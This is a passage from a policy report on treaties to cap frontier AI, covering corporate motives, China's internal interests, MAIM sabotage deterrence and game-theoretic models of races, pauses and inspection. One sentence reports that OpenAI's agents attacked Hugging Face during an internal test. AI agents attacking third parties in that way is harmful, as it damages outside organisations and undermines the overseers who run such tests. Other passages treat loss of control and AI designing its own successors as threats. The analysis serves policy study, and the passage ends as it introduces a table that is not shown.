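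The potential beneficiaries would also be harder to organize. People who own houses on a threatened coast know they are at risk, but an AI catastrophe could harm everyone, so no particular group has more reason than others to pay for a campaign against it. By the logic of asset revaluation, pressure for limits should come first from people who expect a specific loss, such as banks that fear cyber attacks or illustrators who fear for their income. Chesterman describes one case that fits. In mid-2026, worries about cybersecurity led the Trump administration to arrange for officials to examine frontier models before release, although the scheme was voluntary. National AI laws, which some governments have passed without waiting for a treaty, offer another test of Aklin and Mildenberger's predictions.

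### Sincere concern or a protected lead

Some of the people with the most to lose from a limit have spoken in favour of slowing down. In 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed it, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta dissented. Employees in the industry signed a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*.

This seems to conflict with the theory, since companies don't usually call for limits on their own products. These people may sincerely fear what they are building, or they may support a limit because it would protect the companies that are already ahead. Just Security attributes earlier statements at least partly to the second motive, arguing that the largest companies ask for regulation in the hope that favorable rules will strengthen their position and raise their competitors' costs.

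An example with invented numbers shows why the two explanations are hard to tell apart. While the race continues, a leading developer's existing models are worth only 30, because rivals will soon overtake them, and its expected future models are worth 70. A challenger's existing models are worth 5 and its expected future models 45. A cap removes the future models but makes existing ones more valuable, because nobody can train anything better.

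| | Leading developer | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the race continues safely | 100 | 50 |
| Value under a cap | 80 | 10 |

If neither company sees any danger, both oppose the cap. Now suppose both believe that the race has a 25 percent chance of ending in a disaster that would destroy them, and that a cap would prevent it. Racing is then worth 75 to the leader and 37.5 to the challenger. The leader now supports the cap and the challenger still opposes it, even though they agree about the risk. The leader supports the cap if it puts the chance of disaster above 20 percent, but the challenger does so only if it puts the chance above 80 percent.

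So a leader's support for a limit can be both sincere and self-interested, and a challenger's opposition doesn't prove that it thinks the technology is safe. Zuckerberg's dissent fits the pattern of leaders supporting limits and challengers opposing them, because Meta has been trying to catch up. Musk's endorsement fits less well, because xAI also started years after OpenAI. Sincere concern would explain his endorsement better if his actions matched his words, but in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and launched xAI the same year.

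Endorsements of a slower pace also commit developers to little until someone proposes terms. Chesterman notes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing each specific proposal. A leading developer's support would be more revealing if the rule threatened its own lead as well as its rivals' progress. One such rule would set a cap low enough for small developers to reach and require the deletion of larger existing models. A company that cared only about its position would instead ask for a freeze at the current level.

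A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its statements. Anthropic quarrelled publicly with the US Department of Defense in early 2026, after Amodei asked that the military not use its model Claude for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. A company that wanted only revenue would be unlikely to quarrel with such a large customer. This supports the view that Anthropic's leaders hold some principles even at the risk of losing business, although the dispute was about uses of an existing model, not the speed of development.

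The employees' letter is somewhat stronger evidence of concern than the executives' statements, because employees don't set their company's strategy and signing may annoy the people who do. It isn't conclusive, since many employees in the industry own shares, and a rule that protected their company's lead would also protect the value of those shares.

### Anthropic's condition

The domestic theory has more difficulty explaining Anthropic's 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety commitments. The policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic rewrote it so that the company's restraint depends on its lead over competitors.

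This is the reciprocity that Aklin and Mildenberger failed to find in climate policy. Anthropic will hold back when doing so would not let others get ahead, which is how a player in a prisoner's dilemma reasons. A compliance theorist could fairly say that if a company with unusually strong public commitments to safety won't stop alone, everyone else needs verification and enforcement too.

But asset values can explain the same decision. In the example above, the leading developer is worth 80 under a cap that binds everyone. If it stops alone, its rivals overtake it, so it has no future models to sell and its existing ones are worth at most 30. A longer lead keeps its existing models ahead for longer, so a short pause loses it less money. A company that wanted only to protect its assets would therefore adopt much the same condition as one that feared its rivals would be less careful. A conflict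 over assets can itself be a prisoner's dilemma among firms.

Climate policy may be a poor guide to AI agreements because falling behind is more dangerous in AI. Sweden could tax carbon for decades while the United States did not, and at worst it risked some factories moving away. A developer that stops building frontier AI while its rivals continue may lose its whole business, and a government that stops might face a much stronger opponent. Reciprocity should therefore matter more for AI than it does for carbon taxes.

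The need for a treaty also depends on which competitors companies fear. If one company paused, an American rival could catch up well within the roughly six months that MIRI's team allowed for the nearest Chinese company to do so. If American companies mainly fear each other, Congress could solve most of the problem without a treaty by passing a law that binds them all at once. The obstacle would then be the companies that stood to lose from the law. If American companies mainly fear Chinese ones, a national law would not remove that fear, and they would have a strong argument against it.

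### Interests inside China

China's government has shown that it can impose heavy losses on the owners of technology companies. Just Security describes a purge from 2020 to 2023 that cut the companies' share value by trillions of dollars and split Alibaba into six units, and questions whether Washington or Brussels would accept such damage. If Chinese leaders wanted a cap, private shareholders would probably be less able to stop them than American shareholders would be to stop Congress. But the purge mostly hit consumer internet businesses, and leaders might be more reluctant to damage an industry they regard as important to national strength.

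The more serious conflicts may be inside the Chinese state. The central government judges local officials partly by growth and investment, and some provinces have AI businesses to protect. Anhui has the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and Guizhou has built its development plans around data centres. Officials there would bear much of the loss from a cap, while the whole country would benefit from the added safety.

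These officials could not veto a treaty, but they could weaken it afterwards. During China's campaign against air pollution, which began in 2013, some local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and interfered with monitoring equipment to protect their factories. Compliance improved after Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed local governments. Local officials might shield an AI laboratory in the same way. Foreign inspectors would record a Chinese violation, and an enforcement theorist would recommend a penalty large enough to deter China. A distributional theorist would reply that the people who broke the rule had never gained from it, and that a penalty on the whole country might hardly affect them.

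China's companies also have conflicting interests. Its frontier developers would like to buy better American chips. Its chip makers, such as Huawei and SMIC, compete with those chips, and American export controls have given them domestic customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. If the United States offered access to chips in return for a cap, as in the MIRI draft, the offer would benefit the developers at the expense of the chip makers. Officials who want China to be self-sufficient in chips might side with the chip makers.

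The same offer would divide American companies. Nvidia would gain customers, while American developers would lose the advantage that export controls give them over Chinese rivals. American chip makers and Chinese developers would therefore have reason to lobby for the exchange, and American developers and Chinese chip makers to lobby against it. Even if the two governments agreed on a fair division between their countries, these opponents could unite against it.

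## Critics who reject the cooperative framing, and the replies to them

Compliance and distributional theorists both assume that an agreement on frontier AI is worth having, but many other writers on AI policy don't. Some think a treaty would hurt whichever country kept it, some think the United States could slow the field by itself, and some think threats of sabotage would restrain rivals better than promises. Others support cooperation but object to two powers settling the terms for everyone else.

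### Keeping a treaty that others break

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, support dialogue about AI safety but argue that the United States should sign nothing that formally constrains its AI industry. They regard the American lead in AI as a key part of national security, and expect other countries to use any limit the United States accepts to catch up or overtake it. They also argue that governments cheat on treaties when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that an AI agreement will never bind illiberal governments, noting that China declined to sign even a non-binding blueprint for responsible military AI.

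McBride and Thierer also doubt that anyone could monitor such a treaty. Inspectors could police nuclear weapons because the components were scarce, expensive or hard to move. To police AI, inspectors would probably need deep access to models, data and code, and McBride and Thierer think competing states and companies would refuse it. The first government AI safety institutes had this problem when companies denied them early access to new systems.

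How much access inspectors need depends on what the treaty forbids. They would have to examine AI systems to check a promise that the systems are fair or aligned, but to check a compute cap they mainly need to find the chips and watch for large training runs. They could do much of this without seeing the models. The objection has more force against the MIRI draft, which would require developers to report their code and data before medium-sized runs.

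McBride and Thierer have a stronger argument when they say that advanced systems are getting cheaper to train. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, favour cooperation but expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

The claim that agreements never bind illiberal states is too strong. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention but destroyed the missiles banned by the INF Treaty, which had inspections.

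Negotiators also have a standard way to protect a state from being the only one to hold back, which is to write the treaty so that it binds nobody until enough important countries have ratified it. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialized ones that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by all 44 listed states, including the United States and China. Under a similar clause, the United States could keep developing frontier AI until China had also ratified the limits.

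Such a clause addresses states' fear of complying alone, but it can make the terms harder to settle because it gives bargaining power to whoever joins last. Once the United States had rejected Kyoto, the protocol could not reach the required 55 percent of emissions without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, and the United States and China are among the states that have not ratified it.

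### Whether the United States could slow the field alone

*America First*, a 2026 Substack essay, questions the need for a treaty. Its writer sympathizes with the employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, but thinks global coordination would be slow and perhaps unnecessary. On a simplified view of the industry, American companies advance the frontier and Chinese companies follow by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese progress depends on American models, the United States could slow both countries by slowing its own releases.

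The evidence for that dependence is thin. It consists mostly of posts on the social network X, prompted by the Chinese company Moonshot's release of its model Kimi K3, and independent researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of how much various factors contributed to the model. The writer isn't sure how confident Leech is in the estimate, calls the whole argument speculation, and concedes that Chinese developers invented several techniques that American developers now use.

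Other accounts give Chinese developers more credit. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's developers attributed their success partly to better algorithms when they released R1 in January 2025. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, treats DeepSeek's models as proof that Chinese companies could build advanced systems despite American export controls. But a developer has reason to credit its own ingenuity, and success with fewer chips doesn't rule out copying. Neither account measures how much of the progress came from American models.

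A rough calculation shows why the amount of copying matters. Suppose half of Chinese progress comes from copying, and American companies stop improving their models. Chinese companies could still copy the models already on the market, so they might catch up in about seven months, as they would now. They would then progress at half their present speed, and a year later they would be ahead by six months' worth of progress at today's rate. If copying accounts for nine-tenths, they would be ahead by only about five weeks' worth. The United States gains time in both cases, but it could stop for years without a treaty only if Chinese progress depended almost entirely on copying.

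The essay also raises the possibility that American companies could release new capabilities more slowly while continuing to advance in private. This would protect their lead but leave much of the danger in place, because a system can do harm before anyone sells it. The essay links the new interest in pacing to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Private progress would also give rivals more reason to steal models they could no longer copy from public releases.

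To address the lack of evidence, the writer usefully proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's performance comes from the public capabilities of American ones. A high figure would strengthen the case for acting alone, but if the figure were low, American companies would risk their lead by doing so.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a moratorium without verification would have no force. They expect fear to restrain states instead, through an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state alone had superintelligence, it might invent weapons that overwhelmed its rivals, perhaps even those with nuclear arms. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, first through covert interference and cyberattacks and, if those failed, with missile strikes on data centres.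 Because states would expect this, none would openly try to dominate the others.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of attacks on AI projects already exists by default and that governments should make it more predictable. It recommends that states tell each other what conduct would provoke an attack, and that they build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help.

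MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, which works because the victim of a first strike can strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes the comparison with a simple model. Let *V* be what a state gains if its first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, π the chance that it does, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of attacking. A strike pays only if

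*V* > [*I* + (1 − π) × *D*] ÷ π.

If *I* is 10 and *D* is 100, *V* must exceed 120 when the strike would work half the time, and 1,000 when it would work one time in ten. A state whose missiles can survive an attack can therefore wait safely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that waiting is not safe in an AI race, because the winner would dominate the loser completely, leaving it no second strike, and the loser would also suffer if the winner lost control of its system.

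Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, since rivals would disable a project before it succeeded. But rivals would have to know when a project was getting close, and Arnold doubts that they could. A new algorithm, unlike chips and data centres, isn't visible from outside, and the success of R1 surprised senior American officials. Spies would have to watch many laboratories, and a breakthrough might come faster than they could report it. A government could mistake a national cloud-computing programme for a bid for superintelligence and attack it, or it could miss a real bid. Spying might also raise tensions, because a spy who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to build the same thing.

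David Abecassis makes a related objection in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to react. They reply that most projections allow months or years, and that states could agree on earlier triggers if they had better ways to monitor each other.

Researchers at RAND raised a problem with enforcement. A state that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its AI project, but so does a state that defies the threat and is sabotaged. If sabotage does no further damage, defiance has little downside. Suppose superintelligence is worth 10 to the state that builds it, and sabotage works nine times in ten. Trying is still worth 1 on average, so the threat deters only if the failed project wastes more than that or the attack does wider damage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is useful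 even against a determined rival, because it would make the rival spend resources on protection, steer it away from the riskiest methods, and expose its intentions if it pressed on.

Others question whether a government would carry out the threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either nuclear-armed power going to war over an activity that seems harmless, and they point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they don't rule out war, since the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and an obvious intelligence explosion might frighten a rival into acting.

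In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the forecast into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it would attack effectively enough to delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These figures are one analyst's judgements, but they show that MAIM restrains the leader only if several uncertain steps all happen.

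Deterrence might not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers it promising, but expects it to slow AI rather than stop it permanently. If states protected their projects well against cyberattack, rivals could deter them only by threatening missile strikes, which would be very dangerous. Some RAND researchers nonetheless recommend resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI industry harder to disrupt, much as the superpowers protected their nuclear forces in the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also considers how foreign governments might fear for their countries' survival if only the United States had such powerful AI. But Delaney notes that it is hard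 to see what promise would still bind a country that powerful.

The best reply to the case for deterrence is that deterrence needs most of what a treaty needs. Delaney thinks stable deterrence depends on verification, because a state that can't confirm its rival's restraint has reason to break out first. Hendrycks and Khoja largely agree. They write that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement, and they doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt without some way to detect and stop violations. MIRI's draft treaty already allows members to sabotage or bomb a dangerous project. The remaining disagreement is mostly about order. MIRI wants governments to agree on limits and back them with force, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of force to push governments towards limits.

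### Countries outside a two-power deal

In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) objects that a debate about the United States and China overlooks most of the world. Turbov's team at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy analysed 1,041 policy documents produced over a decade by the United Nations, NATO, the African Union, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN and other international bodies. The team found that these organizations had settled on similar priorities, although it had expected the rivalry between Washington and Beijing to have split them into camps. The shared priorities included accountability for automated decisions, data protection, and uses of AI in health and climate policy.

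The organizations favor different methods for making AI decisions transparent. The Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on human officials to authorize the decisions, ASEAN wants people to be told when AI affects a decision about them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. Turbov argues that countries can cooperate without waiting for a grand bargain between the superpowers if they accept each other's methods as equivalent.

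This is good evidence that many governments want rules for AI, but it is less informative about limits on frontier development. Policy documents record what organizations say they want, and a broad word such as "accountability" can hide serious disagreements. The shared priorities also do not include a cap on the most capable systems. The idea of equivalent methods works less well for a cap, too. Two countries can explain an AI decision in different ways and both protect the person affected, but limits of 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP allow very different systems.

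Turbov's wider argument about power matters more for a treaty. If ASEAN's members relied on one country's AI for critical infrastructure, that country would gain leverage over their decisions. A treaty that let today's leaders keep their frontier systems and barred everyone else from building new ones could make such dependence permanent. India made a similar complaint about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it never signed. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister that year, attacked a system that let a few states keep nuclear weapons and denied them to the rest. *America First* reports that Chinese leaders have already spoken against "new historical injustices" in AI.

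Another risk is that the United States and China would agree on terms that suit only them. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, lists several areas where they might still cooperate, including safety tests and research on the risks of open models. The list also includes resisting limits on how governments use AI, because American agencies are adopting facial recognition and data-sharing practices closer to China's. Werbach doubts that either country would give up military uses such as finding secret flaws in an enemy's software. An agreement could therefore restrain private developers everywhere while leaving both governments free to use AI against their own citizens and other countries.

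Supporters of a two-power deal can answer that frontier AI is concentrated in a few countries, and that talks among nearly two hundred countries would take far too long. The dependence already exists without a treaty, and would probably deepen if the race continued. Whether a treaty made it worse would depend on its terms, such as whether it froze present levels or set a low equal cap.

That reply meets the objection only if other countries have some say over the terms. Their governments have asked for one, but McBride and Thierer, unlike Turbov, think that countries which do not build AI want it partly to hold back American industry. A concession that satisfied Turbov might therefore confirm American suspicions that the treaty was aimed at the United States.

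### Whether AI is a race

Some defenders of cooperation think the critics are wrong to see AI as a race. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) argue that a race needs a prize only one side can have, whereas many people can run the same AI model at once. For example, DeepSeek publishes its models, and an American can use one without leaving less for anyone else.

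Babic and Wong compare the situation facing the United States and China to a stag hunt, a game from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so hunters settle for a rabbit only when they don't trust the others to stay. For the two countries, the benefits of cooperating would include commercial gains and fewer dangerous mistakes, such as overestimating a threat from the other side.

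Changing one payoff turns the earlier prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the earlier game, a state that raced while the other held back received 4. In the table below, it receives 2.5, less than the 3 it would get from joint restraint.

| | Trailing state holds back | Trailing state races |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| Leading state races | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A state that is sure its rival will hold back will now hold back too, but one that expects its rival to race will still race. With these numbers, a state that is unsure should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will too. Verification would still help by giving each side the confidence to hold back.

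If racing alone is worth *W*, the required confidence is 1 ÷ (4 − *W*). This reaches certainty when *W* is 3, and at higher values no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice. So Babic and Wong are right only if a lone winner would gain less than it would by cooperating. McBride and Thierer expect the leader in AI to gain large strategic advantages, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a lone superintelligence could let one state dominate all the others. Babic and Wong do not address that possibility. Both sides can use the same published model, but that doesn't help if the winner keeps its best one secret.

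Defenders can question whether the prize is that large. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon's doubt that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure and disarm a nuclear power. They stress that a winner could lose control of its own system, which would make winning less valuable for everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) also challenges the assumption that a moratorium goes against a state's self-interest. Governments might accept these arguments in principle and still disagree about the size of the risk.

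Defenders of cooperation also argue that talk of a race helps to cause one. Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that American officials now believe that whoever first builds human-level AI will gain a decisive advantage. If Chinese leaders adopted the same belief, he argues, they might take action against Taiwan because of its chip factories. He also argues that American export controls have blocked progress on a safety regime that China would have to join. He proposes starting talks between the two governments, relaxing some controls as a gesture of trust, and bringing Chinese companies into the industry's safety groups.

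Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, and they quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people tied to the United States created almost all of the narrative that it is. American policy is also hard to reconcile with a belief that chips will decide who dominates the world. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China for a 25 percent fee.

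The critics can reply that a government's public silence proves little about its plans. Werbach notes that China's president, Xi Jinping, has urged the country to take the lead in AI, though he has not described it as a race with a finish line. McBride and Thierer point to Chinese investment in telecommunications and data centres abroad as an attempt to set the terms of the technology. Hendrycks and Khoja add that several leading AI companies say they intend to automate AI research, and that governments can't stake their security on the hope that those companies will fail. Triolo's own essay strengthens this reply by describing the race as a self-fulfilling prophecy that has begun to come true. If both governments now fear losing, a change of language won't reassure either one without evidence of what the other is doing.

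### Which objections better inspections would remove

If inspectors could catch every violation immediately and every violator were punished, some of these objections would disappear. McBride and Thierer would no longer have to fear that China would cheat while the United States obeyed, which is a concern about compliance. They would probably still object to giving up the American lead, even to a rival that kept every promise. That objection is about distribution, and a treaty that preserved the lead would partly address it.

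Better inspections would leave the argument of *America First* untouched. It is about distribution, because it concerns the leading state's race payoff.

Deterrence is mainly a theory of compliance. Its supporters and critics argue over whether states can detect a dangerous project, and whether the threat of sabotage is large and believable enough to stop it. With perfect inspections, the false alarms Arnold describes would disappear, and sabotage could serve as the penalty for breaking an agreed limit. Babic and Wong also treat the problem as one of trust, which inspections can supply, but they leave open how states should divide the gains from cooperation.

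The objection to a two-power deal is about distribution. Reliable enforcement would make an unequal treaty a greater burden on the countries it disadvantaged, since they could no longer evade its terms.

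## When a leading state and a trailing state would both sign and keep an agreement

Several researchers have formally modeled whether a state would sign an agreement and whether it would then keep it. Their results differ on whether the leading or the trailing state is harder to satisfy, mainly because the models assume different agreement terms.

### When a race stops being a prisoner's dilemma

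The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries. Both want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety.

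One of the two countries is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer harm *c* from misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

A country that accelerates while its rival doesn't raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when this advantage is worth more than the cost:

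(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and *x* is 0.25, the advantage is worth 20. When *c* is above 20, the game becomes a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate, because it will incur *c* either way. Abraham and colleagues therefore want verification in this case as well.

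They also study a version in which the countries choose again in every round until one builds AGI. In an ordinary repeated game, players can punish a cheater later. Here the game ends when AGI arrives, so a cheater that wins quickly escapes punishment. Let *q* be the chance that a round passes without AGI, *C* what each country earns in such a round if both hold back, and *F* what a country earns if it accelerates alone. If each country commits to one pace for the whole game, joint restraint is stable when

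(1 − *q*) × [(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *q* × (*C* − *F*).

Suppose *c* is 10 in the example above, so the bracket is also 10. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, a country has to earn only about 1.1 more per round from restraint than from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn 10 more. A country might well earn more by accelerating, because it would have better products to sell, and then this condition fails. The threat of permanent retaliation could still sustain restraint if AGI is far enough off and both countries earn more per round when both hold back than when both accelerate.

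The two countries in the RAND model are identical, so neither leads and they have no dispute over terms. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies, one of which can be ahead, and think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company chooses how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at a fixed speed. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible.

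When the risk is low, both companies race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last, and when the risk is high, only restraint can. Under restraint, the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then waits while the company behind races to catch up. This resembles the Catch-up draft, except that the leader gives up its lead without a treaty because a disaster would hurt it more. The leader can do this only if it can see what its rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, since a cheater can then build a larger lead before anyone responds.

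Other writers argue about which game the race resembles. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, holds that a state would break an agreement on superintelligence only if it believed another state was breaking it, so the agreement could hold even if verification were far from perfect. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly good, even for a selfish player. In terms of the RAND condition, both claim that *c* is large compared with the prize.

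*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues the opposite. When countries overfish, the fishery shrinks, everyone can see the damage, and the reward for cheating falls. AI has no clear equivalent to any of this. A lead can grow over time, safety failures inside a rival's laboratory are hard to see, and there may be only one round. The essay concedes that the dilemma would disappear if both sides believed that whoever raced would probably lose control of what they built, but it expects this belief to require evidence and persuasion.

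### A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their study of controls built into AI chips, ask whether a state would keep an agreement and then whether a state that is already ahead would join one. They set the value of the agreement to each state at 1, and the value of losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. Let *U* be the value of winning, *p* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *k* the chance that a state that cheats first goes on to win if there is no catastrophe. A state keeps the agreement when

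*U* × (1 − *p*) × *k* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for *U* and at least 0.1 for *p*. They base the figure for *p* partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. With these values, a state complies as long as cheating gives it less than a 74 percent chance of winning. Quick detection helps because it keeps *k* close to one half. The limit is sensitive to the value of winning, and drops to 56 percent if *U* is 2.

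The leading state decides whether to join by applying the same test to its chance of winning an open race. Aarne and Petrie write that a state with an 80 percent chance could still have reason to join, given plausible values. With their example values it would not join, because racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the agreement's value of 1. If the other values stayed the same, it would join if the chance of catastrophe were above one in six.

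Otherwise, they suggest, the trailing state could offer concessions. At these values, a concession worth a little over 0.08 would be enough. The trailing state would still do better than in a race, from which it expects only 0.27, because it expects 1 from the agreement before the concession.

In the model, defeat by a rival is no better than extinction. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is unrealistic, since a government would presumably rather lose to other humans than to a machine. If defeat is less bad than extinction, racing and cheating are somewhat more attractive than the model implies.

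### Pauses that preserve the lead

In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, the trailing state is harder to satisfy. Each state either pauses or races. Racing makes a state faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent risk of losing control of its system. If both pause, they still compete, but with full safety, and the leading state keeps its chance of winning. The model's pause is therefore closer to the Freeze draft than to an equal split.

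The preprint measures all payoffs relative to a safe victory, which is worth 1. Let *C* now be the harm from losing control and *r* the chance that a state's rival would win if both paused. If losing safely is worth nothing and uncertainty about the technology is low, the preprint's formulas reduce to two conditions. When its rival pauses, a state also pauses if *C* is at least 5.18*r* − 1. It pauses even when its rival races if *C* is at least 19.7*r* − 1. The table applies these conditions to a leading state with an 80 percent chance of winning and to two equal states.

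| Lowest cost of losing control at which a state pauses | Leading state | Trailing state | Either of two equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| If its rival pauses | 0.04 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Even if its rival races | 2.9 | 14.8 | 8.9 |

The leading state will join a pause even if losing control of AI would be only 4 percent as bad as winning the race would be good. The trailing state will join only if losing control would be at least 3.1 times as bad as winning would be good, because a pause leaves it with a one-in-five chance of winning, which it can improve by taking less care over safety. If losing the race without anyone losing control were worth 30 percent as much as winning, instead of nothing, the 3.1 would fall to 1.9.

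In Gan's model, where a pause also preserves each country's share of control, a larger share for the leader shortens the agreement. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 from a pause that both keep, 3.2 from a successful secret advance, and 1 from a race. With these payoffs, a 32 percent chance of detecting a secret advance in time is enough to deter cheating.

But both countries continue to accumulate chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later will catch up sooner. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, and less than 6 if it started two years in. Inspectors have to look harder as this time shrinks, until the burden of inspection outweighs the benefit of the pause. If the two countries would have equal control after a race, the pause can last until about month 19. If the leader would have 60 percent, it can last only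 until about month 3, because the follower gains less from the pause and is more tempted to cheat. These dates come from illustrative payoffs and are not forecasts.

### A worked example

The following example is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. The winner of a race gets 100 and the loser gets 0, and the leading state wins with probability 0.8. With probability *p*, the race instead ends in a catastrophe that costs each state 100. An agreement removes that risk and gives the two states 100 to divide. The race payoffs are

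leading state: 80 × (1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 80 − 180*p*

trailing state: 20 × (1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 20 − 120*p*.

When *p* is 0.1, the leading state expects 62 from a race and the trailing state expects 8. An agreement is worth 100, which is 30 more than the two payoffs combined. The leading state refuses an equal split, because 50 is less than 62. Both states would gain from any split that gives the leading state between 62 and 92 and the trailing state the rest.

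Both states also have to keep the agreement. A state that cheats without being caught wins unless there is a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 100 × 0.9 − 100 × 0.1 = 80. A state that is caught gets its race payoff. If inspectors detect cheating with probability *d*, the leading state complies when its share is at least 80 − 18*d*, and the trailing state complies when its share is at least 80 − 72*d*. The table shows the detection probability each split requires.

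| Split (leading : trailing) | Detection that deters the leading state | Detection that deters the trailing state | Detection the agreement needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 : 38 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 68 : 32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 75 : 25 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 80 : 20 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 92 : 8 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a split of 68 to 32, inspectors must catch two-thirds of attempts to cheat, the lowest proportion for any split. The leading state would gain 12 from cheating unnoticed and lose 6 if caught, while the trailing state would gain 48 or lose 24, so each is deterred when it is twice as likely to be caught as to go unnoticed. If the leading state's share rises to 75, the leading state has less reason to cheat but the trailing state has more, so inspectors must catch about 76 percent of attempts.

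Negotiators therefore have to consider the terms and verification together. If inspectors can catch 70 percent of attempts, the leading state's share has to be between about 67 and 70. If they can catch 90 percent, it can be between about 64 and 85. Better inspections make more agreements possible and, as Fearon's argument implies, give the two governments more to bargain over. Well-chosen terms can also make up for some weakness in the inspections.

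The example also reconciles the earlier models, which assume different kinds of agreement. Aarne and Petrie assume an equal agreement, so the leading state is the one that might refuse it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* and Gan assume agreements that preserve the lead, so the trailing state has more reason to cheat.

### How perceived danger changes both problems

A higher chance of catastrophe lowers what both states expect to gain from racing and from cheating. The leading state had more to gain from the race, so it loses more and will accept a smaller share. The next table repeats the calculation for different values of *p*.

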